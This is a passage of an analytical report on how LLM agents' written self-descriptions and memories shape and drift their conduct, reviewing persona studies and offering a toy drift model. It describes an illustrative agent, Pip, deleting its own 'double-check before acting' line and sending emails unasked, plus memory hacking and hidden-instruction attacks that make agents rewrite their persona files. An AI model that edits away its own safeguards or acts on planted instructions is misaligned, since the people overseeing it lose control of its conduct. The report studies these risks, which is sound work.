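Park and colleagues tested whether this design made the characters more believable. At the end of the two days, they interviewed the characters about themselves, their memories, their plans, their likely reactions to events and their reflections. They recruited 100 people online, who each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five sets of answers from most to least believable. One set came from the full system, and three came from versions that couldn't use some or all of the memory stream. Crowdworkers wrote the fifth in the character's voice after watching the replay. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a method for rating players of multiplayer games.

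| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. The restricted versions answered from memories that the full system had produced, so the gaps might have been wider if each version had generated its own memories over the two days.

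Reflection seems to have helped most where a character had to combine many small facts. Maria had spoken to Wolfgang often, but without reflection she didn't know what to get him for his birthday. With it, she suggested something related to mathematical music composition.

The ratings measure how believable a 2023 model's answers were to people who had watched the replay, not whether a character stayed the same. A character that had changed a great deal could still have ranked first if the changes made sense given its experiences.

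### Isabella's new interest in literature

Park and colleagues reported evidence of change in their discussion of errors. While Isabella was planning a Valentine's Day party, other characters kept suggesting ideas that didn't fit her interests or characteristics, including a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event, yet she rarely refused. When the researchers later asked whether she liked English literature, she replied, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" They concluded that the interests of others had shaped her own over time. They suspected the cause was instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, because the characters were generally polite and cooperative.

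Such a change could plausibly happen through the memory stream. The software stored Isabella's conversations about Shakespeare as memories. It could retrieve them when someone asked about literature, and it could use reflection to turn them into a statement about her tastes.

But this is one character's answer to a leading question. A model trained to be agreeable might have given the same answer on the first morning, before anyone had mentioned Shakespeare, in which case her interests hadn't shifted. Telling the difference would have required asking her the same question at the start, along with some neutral ones. Her answer also doesn't show whether she would have spent an afternoon reading.

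*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that the agreeableness was there from the start. In its simulated discussions, agents received value profiles based on the World Values Survey. They often failed to express those values from the outset and changed comparatively little afterward. A language model judged which values the dialogue expressed, so the frequencies are approximate.

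In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether characters lose track of who they are when they infer it from memory. They simulated an election between a conservative candidate, Alice, and a progressive one, Bob, over seven game hours. In the baseline version, a model inferred each candidate's identity from memory at every step, as in Smallville. Each hour, the candidates answered 20 questions about themselves, on topics such as their profession and core values, and software measured how close in meaning their answers were to the correct ones.

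The baseline scores averaged about 0.56 with GPT-4o, 0.53 with GPT-4o mini and 0.51 with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. The scores fell over time with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Platnick and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, in which new experiences crowd out the memories that define the character.

In another version, the candidates could look up facts about themselves in a fixed profile. With GPT-4o mini, this raised Alice's score in the final hour from 0.51 to 0.58 and Bob's from 0.52 to 0.60. The candidates could also consult the profile during the quiz, so part of the gain may come from looking up the answers. Each version ran only four times per model, and the researchers wrote the profiles by hand. The experiment supports the idea of dilution, but baseline scores were low throughout, so the candidates' self-knowledge seems to have been weak from the start.

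### Reflection that writes to a profile

In Smallville, a reflection is one memory among many and may never reach the summary. In some later systems, reflection can directly change a lasting profile. Ng and colleagues describe one such system, MICROVERSE, where agents start to reflect when the total importance of their new memories reaches a set threshold, as in Smallville. Unlike Smallville's agents, they can then rewrite their own stated values, boundaries, personality and goals.

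*Emergi-PersonaOS* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires several steps before an experience can change the profile. The system separates lasting "persona beliefs", which include personality traits, values, goals and a life story, from the "persona state", which describes how the character is at the moment. During a conversation, it adjusts only the state, so a character can be curt with a rude visitor without its personality changing.

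Afterwards, the system looks for events that might justify a lasting change and drafts a revision. It works out what caused the change and what the event means to the character, and tests how the character would behave under the revision. A review then accepts, rejects or postpones the revision. Each accepted revision becomes a new version, recorded with its evidence and the situations it applies to.

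Under this procedure, Pip's conclusion might have become "sends routine reminders to this manager without asking", or been held back until there was more evidence. Fu and colleagues showed that the procedure can run by demonstrating it on a television character's dialogue, but a reviewer that is itself a language model might approve the same hasty generalisations that the first model wrote. Fu and colleagues contrast their design with Evolving Agents, a 2024 system whose agents develop new traits by reflecting on several days of behaviour, with no stated conditions for when a revision should take effect.

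Other systems change things close to the profile, such as the agent's opinions. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory system in which an agent has a short first-person background and a set of numbers for its disposition. The software turns the numbers into sentences for the prompt, such as "You are generally trusting". The disposition influences how the agent updates its stored opinions and observations when it reflects. An agent described as trusting might therefore form increasingly trusting opinions while its disposition numbers stay the same.

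Reflection can also make an agent harder to change. In *ScioMind* (2026), a simulation of how opinions spread, each agent writes a reflection after every step about the messages it received and how far its beliefs moved. These reflections feed into an "anchor" for the agent's beliefs, which gets stronger as reflections accumulate. The agent could therefore become more fixed in its views with every reflection, whereas Isabella seemed to become more open to other people's views.

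*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) argues that most self-improving agents can "summarize a lesson" but cannot "change who they are", because they update a skill, a memory or a policy. Its own design updates a representation of personality instead. The distinction between lessons and personality is less clear in practice. "Ruth prefers not to see drafts" is a lesson about Ruth, but an agent that reads it before every email may behave exactly like one whose profile describes it as bold.

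It also matters whether the reflections respond to what happened. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 invented personas a personality questionnaire, presented each with a major life event such as a promotion or a divorce, asked for a first-person reflection, and repeated the questionnaire. They used 11 events and 11 models, and kept each persona's written description the same throughout.

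In follow-up checks, the scores changed more after a life event than on a retest without one, and the change was still detectable after three turns of unrelated conversation. But traits changed about as often when research on people has found no clear effect of the event as when it has found one. The changes also varied three to four times less between personas than between people. The models seem to have applied a fairly general pattern of how a life event changes someone to very different characters.

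If reflection worked the same way in a system with a writable profile, the profile would record the model's habits as if they were lessons from experience. Fu and colleagues cite these results as a reason to require evidence before making a lasting change. The new scores also matched the personas' choices in test scenarios only to a limited extent that varied by model.

### Inference compared with direct editing

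An inferred self-description leaves a better record of its origins than an edited one. The new line in Pip's persona block was added without a recorded reason. In the memory-stream version, an engineer who finds the reflection "Pip works fast and doesn't need to check first" can follow its pointers to one complaint and one successful email, and see how little evidence supports it. The summary has no pointers, however, so to trace one of its sentences, the engineer would need to know which memories the software retrieved for it.

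*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* recommends that agents cite the memories behind their conclusions, which it calls "reflection grounding". In its example, an agent must cite three specific failures before concluding that a service is unreliable. Park and colleagues prompt the model for citations but set no minimum, and a model can cite a memory that doesn't support its claim.

The survey calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of memory built on reflection. After its first reflection, Pip might conclude that "Ruth values Pip for its speed", citing that reflection and Ruth's complaint. A third reflection, "Pip is at its best when it acts on instinct", could then cite the first two as if they were separate evidence, though both are based on what happened that same Tuesday. As the statements become more abstract, they more closely resemble answers to a query about Pip's core characteristics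 and are more likely to be included in the summary.

The original evidence can also be false. Yuriko, a resident of Smallville, described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations* because the language model had learned about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. Remarks like this can enter an agent's memory stream through conversation, and the agent could later treat them as fact when it reflects. Park and colleagues also warn of "memory hacking", in which someone convinces an agent that an event took place when it didn't. An outsider may therefore be able to change an inferred self-description just by telling the agent a memorable lie, without getting it to edit a persona block or gaining access to the text.

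Mistakes are also harder to repair in a memory stream than in a persona block, where an engineer can simply replace the bad line. Deleting a mistaken reflection leaves the later ones that cite it, so the engineer would also have to follow the pointers upwards and remove those. Even then, the stream would still contain accurate memories of the emails Pip had sent without checking, and the model could draw the same conclusion from them at the next reflection.

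## How far a written self-description governs conduct

A line in an agent's self-description affects other people only if the agent acts on it. In the notation used above, conduct depends on the model's weights *w*, the self-description *s* and everything else in the context window, *x*. To isolate what the text contributes, a researcher would run the same model in the same situations with two versions of the text, *s*₀ and *s*₁, and compare the results:

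effect of the text = F(*w*, *s*₁, *x*) − F(*w*, *s*₀, *x*)

F has to be measurable here, such as the average length of Pip's emails or the share Pip sends without asking first. The difference holds only for one model in one set of situations.

The way to test whether an agent follows a line in its self-description depends on whether the line is about style or priorities. "I keep my messages short" is about style, the manner in which an agent does something it was going to do anyway, and a researcher can test it by counting words. "I double-check before acting" is about priorities, which show when two aims conflict, such as sending an email quickly and getting it right. A researcher has to create that conflict and see which aim the agent gives up.

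Some features of conduct could belong to either category. Pip asked Ruth which mailing list to use as a check before an action nobody could undo, but an agent arguing on a forum might end a sentence with a question mark purely for effect. Counting question marks would not distinguish these uses.

### Thirteen agents on a social network

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. A timer started a session about every 20 minutes, so each agent had roughly 400. In every session, the agent was supposed to follow the same seven steps, which included answering replies, commenting on other agents' posts and writing a post if it had something to say.

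One agent, the control, kept OpenClaw's default SOUL.md and AGENTS.md and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents differed from it in their SOUL.md: Oracle (terse and cryptic), Explainer (warm and thorough), Contrarian (a devil's advocate) and Mirror (which adopts the tone of whoever it is talking to). Four more kept the default files but ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. The remaining four had extra rules in AGENTS.md, which gave them high or low autonomy and either allowed or forbade them to keep memories between sessions.

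| What differed from the control | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities joined in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md (4 agents) | 9.3–261.5 | 0–23.4 | 3.2–32.7 | 4–9 |
| Model (4 agents) | 95.6–215.9 | 0–2.6 | 13.6–20.2 | 1–6 |
| Rules in AGENTS.md (4 agents) | 66.2–93.2 | 5.0–18.6 | 4.8–7.0 | 4–11 |
| Nothing (control) | 91.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |

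The personality files produced the widest spread by far. Explainer wrote 28 times as many words per utterance as Oracle. Contrarian had the highest rate of disagreement phrases and Oracle the lowest, although the count includes every "but" and "however", even in ordinary qualifications.

Much of this spread follows from the wording of the files. Oracle's SOUL.md contains the lines "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and "Never ask questions", and its question rate was zero. Explainer's file calls for headers or numbered steps in long responses. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to written instructions about length and manner over hundreds of sessions on a busy public site, even though other agents' posts could have pulled it towards a common style. It does not show that a general statement of character produces conduct the statement doesn't mention.

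The control and the four personality agents also started each session with a message telling them to "engage per your SOUL.md personality". Most OpenClaw agents have SOUL.md in their prompt but get no such reminder, so they might follow the file less closely. The agents on other models received a message that didn't mention SOUL.md, and the agents with extra rules received one that pointed to AGENTS.md. Comparisons between rows of the table therefore mix the effect of the change under study with the effect of the message's wording.

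There was also only one agent of each kind, so nobody knows how much two agents with identical files would have differed. Two of the agents with extra rules, Ghost and Sentinel, had the same cautious instructions, including one against joining new communities without careful consideration. Yet Sentinel took part in four communities and Ghost in eleven, the most of all thirteen agents. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost never got into the habit of returning to the same places because it had to treat every session as a fresh start, but chance could also explain the gap. Ghost's rules also favoured short responses, but its utterances were slightly longer than the control's.

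Oracle's file conflicted with the seven steps on one point. It gave a preferred pace of one post or comment per long session, whereas the steps had every agent look for three interesting posts and comment. The number of comments Oracle made per session would have indicated which instruction took priority, but the published results cover the length and wording of its comments, not their number.

None of the thirteen agents could edit its own SOUL.md, because the researchers wanted to prevent drift. The results therefore concern fixed text written by people who knew what behavior they wanted. A line that an agent writes about itself after things go badly may be much vaguer than "Never ask questions".

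In their abstract, Wilson and colleagues call personality specification the dominant lever. When they compare the conditions, however, they conclude that no single layer dominates, and that SOUL.md produces the widest spread because it directly encodes the desired style of output. This later account fits their data better.

### Social feedback and the claim of inertia

In their review of earlier work, Wilson and colleagues cite Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) for the claim that agents on Moltbook show "profound individual inertia", with SOUL.md rather than social feedback determining most of their behaviour. If established, this would be strong evidence that the file influences conduct, but the February 2026 version of Li's paper is about a different subject.

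Li wanted to know which Moltbook agents were acting on their own and which ones humans were prompting. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, in a cycle called the heartbeat, so an agent acting on its own should post fairly regularly. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Li classed accounts that scored below 0.5, about 15% of the total, as autonomous, and took scores above 1, which 55% of accounts had, as a sign of human prompting. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced, such as the agents' lobster-themed religion, began with a clearly autonomous account.

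The study's most relevant finding is that autonomous accounts' posts were slightly more alike than those of human-prompted accounts, with diversity scores of 0.982 and 0.991. Li suggests that the agents' SOUL.md files may explain the extra consistency, but the analysis didn't match posts to files. The study also didn't compare the influence of SOUL.md with that of votes or replies.

Even the classification is open to doubt, because Li gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. Li reports that irregular posters made up 87.7% of those active in the first six hours after a 44-hour shutdown, and concludes that humans came back first. Elsewhere, Li attributes a rise in regular posters over the next few days to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before their owners did.

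Li's work also bears on SOUL.md because an owner's instruction to post about some topic reaches the model as part of *x*, separately from the file. If an agent's posts match its SOUL.md, that may be because the same person wrote the file and keeps prompting the agent. Anyone who observes agents on Moltbook without controlling both the file and the prompts will tend to overestimate the file's influence.

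The phrase about inertia does appear in another Moltbook study, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, which Wilson's team may have had in mind. In that study, agents' later posts were mostly close in meaning to their earlier ones, and the meaning of the most active agents' posts changed least.

To test the effect of votes, Li and colleagues took successive batches of an agent's posts, for example ten at a time, and checked whether the next batch moved towards the best-rated posts and away from the worst-rated. It moved no more than it did when they shuffled the ratings. Agents' later posts also didn't become more similar to the posts they had commented on.

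That is good evidence that agents on Moltbook mostly ignored each other, but it doesn't do much to explain why each agent stayed the same. Li and colleagues attribute the stability to the agent's "underlying model or initial prompt" (*w* or *s* in the notation used here), and their data can't separate the two. The agent's owner is another possible cause. The study assumes that no humans take part, which is hard to reconcile with Li's estimate that more than half of the accounts he could classify had human prompting. Votes also can't influence a model that never reads them, so the result may partly reflect what the software put in the context window.

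The agents' stability is disputed. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which compares datasets from the platform, cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data. It also describes agents as shifting their content towards what attracts upvotes. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the SOUL.md of some agents but not others.

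### When the persona goes missing

An accident with a personal agent shows what can happen when a self-description drops out of the prompt. In February 2026, Paul, an agent running on OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting from its user on Discord by referring to Paul as somebody else and claiming that it couldn't send messages there. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that a long run of automated heartbeat checks had gradually weakened the persona, but 46 replays of the incident with the persona in the prompt didn't reproduce it.

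The cause was a fault in the software, which put the persona in the system prompt when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one. In a test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The conversation history stayed intact, so the model could still read everything it had said as Paul.

Fraile Navarro then ran an experiment on the fault. In some sessions the software supplied the persona on every turn, and in others only on the first. The agent received the original greeting after 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats. A session counted as a failure if the agent treated Paul as someone else, failed to recognise that it was on Discord, or sent the user the code word it was supposed to use for heartbeats.

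None of the 20 sessions with the persona in every prompt failed, compared with 37 of the 40 without it. A single heartbeat was enough to cause failure in all ten sessions that had one, and adding more didn't raise the rate. But when the agent had just had a conversation with a human that was full of references to its persona, it continued as Paul in all 20 sessions, even without the persona text.

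The change could also be invisible until the user asked who was speaking. When the greeting didn't mention Paul by name, ten agents without the persona replied normally, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked. Correcting the agent did not reliably fix this. Of 18 agents that had returned to normal conversation after a correction, only one spoke as Paul when questioned, compared with all 17 that had the persona throughout. Fraile Navarro adopted this classification of the answers after the coders disagreed about the original one, which gave similar figures of 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

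The model followed the self-description whenever the text reached it and departed from it only when the text was absent, so this does not show trained character overriding the self-description. Fraile Navarro attributes the behavior in its absence to the model's trained default. But the remaining 27,478 characters were the standard prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the experiments used as their scaffold. The agent may have been falling back on that prompt as much as on its weights.

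The experiment also measured which name the agent gave itself, but an agent that calls itself Claude might check an email just as carefully as one that calls itself Paul. The results do show that a researcher can't assume SOUL.md was in effect just because the file exists and the agent sounds normal. OpenClaw's developers later fixed the same fault by making the software supply the persona on every turn by default, though the old behaviour remains an option.

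### The same text on three models

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about priorities. It examines whether an agent stays the same when its owner replaces the model and keeps the files. Kang, Hsu and colleagues wrote a persona for a workplace assistant that regards rules as non-negotiable and pressure as "a signal, not a command". They added three invented memories, each of the assistant refusing to cut a corner.

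They gave this text to three models from different companies and tested each on 96 scenarios in 12 regulated fields. The model first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose from a list of possible actions, some of which broke the rules. Then someone challenged its choice. In some scenarios the pressure came from a deadline or a manager, and in others from a person who argued that the rule didn't apply. Each model faced every scenario five times in each of four conditions, including one with the text and one without it, for 5,760 runs in all. Another language model judged the answers.

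| Model | Followed the rules without the text | Followed the rules with the text | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) |

(The figures without the text for DeepSeek and GLM come from subtracting the reported difference.)

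With Gemma, the persona and memories cut violations by about two-thirds and moved the model from last place to first. The gain was largest, at 10 points, when someone argued that the rule didn't apply, although Kang and colleagues treat such breakdowns of the results as exploratory. The same text had no measurable effect on the other two models. Another version, which told the agent that its infrastructure had changed and that it should hold on to its values, made no clear difference to any of the three models.

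The Gemma scenarios made the model choose between compliance and convenience, and a few paragraphs of self-description changed which one it chose. Such text can therefore affect a model's choices as well as its tone.

The null results are harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues suggest that the weights of GLM and DeepSeek largely determined their decisions. But the prompt listed the task's rules in every condition, and in half of the scenarios it also included an instruction to comply. A persona with much the same content could add little, especially when the models already complied more than nine times in ten. The persona also favored the same behavior as the training. A test of whether training can override a self-description would need one that conflicts with the training, such as "I treat rules as suggestions".

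### Trait words and specific instructions

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found a case in which persona text changed what models said about themselves but very little else. They prompted models to adopt personalities, gave them questionnaires and then set them tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides.

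Prompting a model to be agreeable sharply raised its agreeableness score (regression coefficient 3.95) but had no statistically significant effect on its sycophancy (coefficient 0.03). The two scales differ, so the coefficients aren't directly comparable.

This seems to contradict the Moltbook experiment, where agents did what their files described. The wording of the descriptions may explain much of the difference. Oracle's SOUL.md named the behaviour that the researchers later counted. An agreeable persona doesn't mention changing one's mind about a moral dilemma, and the expectation that it would have this effect comes from research on people. A model can follow "never ask questions" without being reserved in general, but to follow "be agreeable" it has to work out what an agreeable character would do in each new situation. If this is right, a self-description governs conduct best where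 it reads like a rule rather than a description of character.

The models in that study ran without memory files or a scaffold, and the newest of them date from 2025. Han and colleagues also checked whether the models' questionnaire scores predicted their behaviour in the direction found in people. The scores did so about half the time for most models, but 82% of the time for Qwen3 235B, one of the largest, so self-reports may predict behaviour better in larger models.

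Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected records of agents working on real tasks, with 80 models and 50 scaffolds, and controlled statistically for the task and the scaffold. Of 318 features of the agents' actions and language, 79 still distinguished one model from another with reasonable consistency. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 planned the most, and GPT-5.1 the least. The models' questionnaire answers barely predicted this behavior. Self-reported extraversion had a correlation of only 0.07 with how energetic an agent's language was.

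This study didn't vary any persona text, so it can't show that training outweighs a self-description. But four of the six broad traits that Zhao and colleagues identified are traits of language, so training affects style as well as priorities, and the text doesn't control style alone. The Moltbook agents' behavior is consistent with this. With the same default SOUL.md, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 216 words per utterance and GPT 5.4 wrote 96.

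Values seem harder to assign than manners. In the simulated discussions described earlier, agents given value profiles often failed to express those values from the outset. A direct test of competing values would be to give one model two opposite statements, such as "I would rather be late than wrong" and "I would rather be wrong than late", and record what it does with real tools when it can't be both prompt and accurate. Repeating the test on a second model would show how far the result depends on the weights.

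### What a revision can be expected to change

If Pip replaces "I keep my messages short" with "I explain everything in full", its emails will very probably get longer as soon as the model reads the new line. The instruction is specific and easy to follow, and most models have no strong tendency against it. Models will probably also follow a narrow rule about action, such as "For routine reminders, I send without asking". But none of the experiments here tested a line that removes a safeguard, so the second prediction is an extrapolation from how readily models follow specific instructions.

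A general claim such as "I am bold" has less influence on conduct. It should change how Pip answers a question about its character, but might not change much about how it handles the mailing list. No revision is likely to erase the underlying model's habits, or to have the same effect after the theatre switches to a different model.

Pip's actual edit added "I act fast and fix mistakes afterwards", whose effect is uncertain for the reasons above, and deleted "I double-check before acting". The deletion resembles the condition in which Kang and colleagues withheld the persona and memories. Withholding them made no measurable difference for GLM, but Gemma broke the rules about three times as often. Whether losing one cautious line does harm could therefore depend on the model. Ruth couldn't find out by asking Pip how careful it is, because all three models stated a strong commitment to the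 rules in every run, with or without the text.

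## Drift over repeated revisions

Pip's edit was a single revision. An agent that works for months may revise its self-description hundreds of times, each time starting from the previous version. Drift is the difference that builds up between an early state and a later one. An agent's text and conduct can each drift without the other. For example, its persona block in December may no longer resemble January's, or it may stop asking before it sends emails.

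### How one revision leads to the next

A self-description shapes what the agent does. The agent's actions, and people's reactions to them, become memories. Those memories prompt a revision, which the model reads before it acts again. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of how OpenClaw agents read and write about themselves, treats this as a literal loop because the model rereads SOUL.md and MEMORY.md at every heartbeat. The agent's sub-agents and owner can also change these files, and an attacker can steer the agent into changing them by hiding instructions in something it reads.

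Suppose Pip, with its new line "I act fast and fix mistakes afterwards", sends Wednesday's reminder without asking any questions, and Ruth replies "Perfect, thank you". On Friday, Pip reviews its week, finds a fast email and a pleased manager, and changes the line to "I act fast and trust my judgement". Pip has treated Wednesday's email as evidence of its character, although it sent the email that way partly because of the line it wrote on Tuesday.

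*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that notes an agent writes in one session affect what it does in the next. The study tested agents that save their own notes. A user made a claim in one chat, and the follow-up chat was a fresh session, so the agent could carry the claim forward only by writing it down. Later generations failed less often, but a saved note still more than doubled the failure rate. Strongly instructing the agents not to save anything brought failures back down to the level of runs that had saved nothing. The notes were about users' claims, not the agent, but a persona block gets back into the context window in much the same way.

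### Where the loop can lead

The text may stop changing. Pip revises its persona block a few times in its first month, and its later reflections produce nothing the block doesn't already cover.

The persona may also drift back towards the model's trained character. If a cautious model keeps checking things despite a bold persona, its memories fill up with records of checking, and an accurate reflection on them will describe an agent that checks. The line describing the agent as bold then gets weaker with each revision, even if nobody objects to it.

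A constant pressure can keep the text moving in one direction. Ruth complains about every slow email and never praises a careful one, so all of Pip's revisions make the text bolder. Each change may be too small for anyone to notice.

The revisions may also have no common direction. A model's word choice is partly random, and each new wording is the starting point for the next, so "quick" can become "brisk" and then "blunt". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related process in stored memories, where every round of summarising removes some detail until the text no longer matches what happened. Fu and colleagues cite research in which repeated rewriting made an agent's record of its experience less useful. But the loss of detail isn't entirely random. Summarising is more likely to remove a qualification such as "except when the list has more than 50 people on it" than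 to add one, so repeated revision will probably make the text more sweeping.

### A toy model of the loop

A toy model, devised for this report as an illustration and not fitted to data, gives a rough sense of when to expect each course. Unlike in the earlier notation, *s* is a number here, and *w* is the weight of the text rather than the weights of the language model.

Take a single trait, such as boldness, and measure it on a numerical scale. Let *s* be the strength of the trait in the self-description and *d* the strength that training gave it in the model. The agent's conduct *b* is a mixture of the two:

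*b* = *ws* + (1 − *w*)*d*

If *w* is 0, the agent ignores its self-description, and if *w* is 1, it acts exactly as described. Experience adds a constant pressure *f*, such as Ruth's impatience. When the agent revises the text, it looks at its own conduct, adds the pressure, and moves the text a fraction *η* of the way towards the result:

*s′* = *s* + *η*(*b* + *f* − *s*)

The text stops changing when the part in brackets is zero. Putting in the formula for *b* turns that part into (1 − *w*)(*d* − *s*) + *f*. The pressure *f* pushes the text by the same amount every time, while the pull back towards the trained default gets stronger as the text moves away from it. They balance at the resting point:

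*s*\* = *d* + *f*/(1 − *w*)

Suppose the trained default is 2 and the pressure is 1. The strength of the trait in the text settles at 4 if *w* is 0.5, and at 7 if *w* is 0.8. If *w* is 1, it never settles. The agent's conduct always matches its text, so its memories contain nothing to counteract the pressure, and every revision adds another *ηf*. The table shows the strength of the trait in a text that starts at 2, with *η* set to 0.2.

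| Weight of the text | After 10 revisions | After 50 revisions | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 7 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 12.0 | None |

After ten revisions, the three agents still look much alike, so an experiment that short could hardly show whether a text is about to stabilize or will keep changing.

The agent's behaviour drifts too, but not as far. It settles at 3 when *w* is 0.5 and at 6 when *w* is 0.8, in both cases one point less bold than the self-description. An agent could therefore settle permanently on a self-description that exaggerates how bold it is.

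Without any pressure, the resting point is the trained default for every *w* below 1. A persona that a developer set at 8 would fall to about 4 after ten revisions if *w* is 0.5, but only to about 6 if *w* is 0.8. If each revision also adds a random change that averages out to zero, the text fluctuates around its resting point when *w* is below 1. When *w* is 1 and there is no pressure, nothing pulls the text back, and its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of revisions, so it is ten times as far away after a hundred revisions as after one.

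Developers usually want an agent that follows its self-description closely. In this model, the more closely an agent follows its self-description, the less its training limits its drift once it can edit that description.

### Read-only text and the assumptions behind the model

When the text is read-only, *η* is 0 and neither the text nor the conduct changes. If the text starts at 2, conduct stays at 2, whereas the conduct of an agent with write access would end up at 3 or 6. Write access can also weaken a trait. With *w* at 0.5 and the text fixed at 8, conduct stays at 5, but if the agent can edit the text under the same pressure, conduct falls to 3 because the text started above its resting point.

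A real agent with a read-only persona file might still change, because its notes and the conversation also influence the model. *ContextEcho* (2026) tests whether models keep the persona of a helpful programming assistant over coding sessions of up to 9,643 steps. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* simulated discussions among agents with fixed profiles. By its strict measure, only 1.9% of GPT-4o personas moved away from the values they had expressed in their first two conversations. Measuring the effect of write access requires comparing agents that can edit their text with agents that can't. Wilson and colleagues couldn't make this comparison in their Moltbook experiment because they let no agents edit their text, to avoid the drift that Scott Shambaugh had described in the agent MJ Rathbun.

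Several of the toy model's assumptions could fail. For example, the weight of the text, *w*, probably isn't constant. Models follow specific instructions more reliably than general descriptions, so if Pip's revisions turn "I am bold" into "I never ask before sending", *w* could rise. It could also fall if the text becomes so extreme that the model resists it.

The pressure also varies, because the agent's conduct changes what it experiences. A bolder Pip will eventually send a draft to 400 people again, and Ruth will then want more checks. Until then, a run of lucky results might increase the pressure.

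The formula also assumes that an agent sees its conduct accurately when it reflects. In practice, the agent reads only a selection of its memories, and its training affects how it writes about them. A model trained to sound conscientious might add conscientious lines to its profile regardless of how it has behaved. The profile would then move back towards the trained character without any change in conduct, and someone who read only the profile would think the agent had reformed.

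### MICROVERSE: rewriting a profile in a desert

Ng and colleagues built MICROVERSE to record how agents change their self-descriptions over time. Twenty-five agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, live in a desert on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent loses water at every tick, the simulation's unit of time, and dies when it runs out. A device in the centre, the siphon, restores about 37 units of water per tick. An agent can take one of eight actions each tick, including moving, trading, talking and attacking.

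The characters range from deeply helpful to ruthless, and their written profiles can include moral boundaries. Veyra, a medic, has the boundary "I will not refuse aid to the dying", while Vell, a poisoner, has only "I will not kill a child". Mire, another of the seven ruthless characters, starts with no boundaries. The software doesn't enforce these boundaries, so an agent can break them.

The agent has an original copy of its profile, which never changes, and a current copy, which it can edit whenever its new memories reach the threshold for reflection. The model then receives both copies and some of the agent's most important memories, and decides whether to revise the current copy. It also receives both copies every time it chooses an action. Pip's old line, by contrast, left its context window within days of the edit.

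#### The scarcity runs

In the main pilot, agents lost one, two or three units of water per tick, depending on the condition. Twenty-five living agents would therefore need 25, 50 or 75 units per tick, so the siphon alone could keep them all alive only in the mildest condition. Ng and colleagues ran each condition three times for up to 300 ticks, with a reflection threshold of 60.

Over the nine runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. Promises not to deceive themselves were the largest group, at 27 (24%). Sela, a teacher searching for her lost pupils, promised to stop lying to herself by calling her fear caution. Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, wrote "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

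The reflection prompt doesn't include the idea of self-deception, so the agents didn't copy it from there. But the prompt does require the model to compare an old description of itself with a current one and decide whether it has changed, which encourages this sort of confession. Ng and colleagues also chose the category after reading the results, and nobody has coded the boundaries independently. The lines may reflect how Haiku writes when asked to examine itself more than they reflect life in a desert.

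Hale, a water-trader "constitutionally allergic to charity", made the longest series of revisions described in the paper. He died before his first reflection in six of the nine runs, but in one he lived long enough to revise his profile five times. He wrote that he had failed to keep his boundaries "through *reorganization*, not through clear choice", and coined the term "search-theater" for appearing to look for something without searching effectively. By the end, his profile described him as capable of self-deception, and he hadn't completed a single trade. His self-description had become much more elaborate, but that doesn't show that he had become a different sort of trader.

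Ng and colleagues had predicted that scarcity would erode moral boundaries. They give detailed figures for one run of each condition.

| | 1 unit per tick | 2 units per tick | 3 units per tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 3 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Agents whose boundaries changed | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Net change in ruthless agents' boundaries | +9 | +1 | 0 |
| Net change in deeply helpful agents' boundaries | +3 | +2 | +2 |

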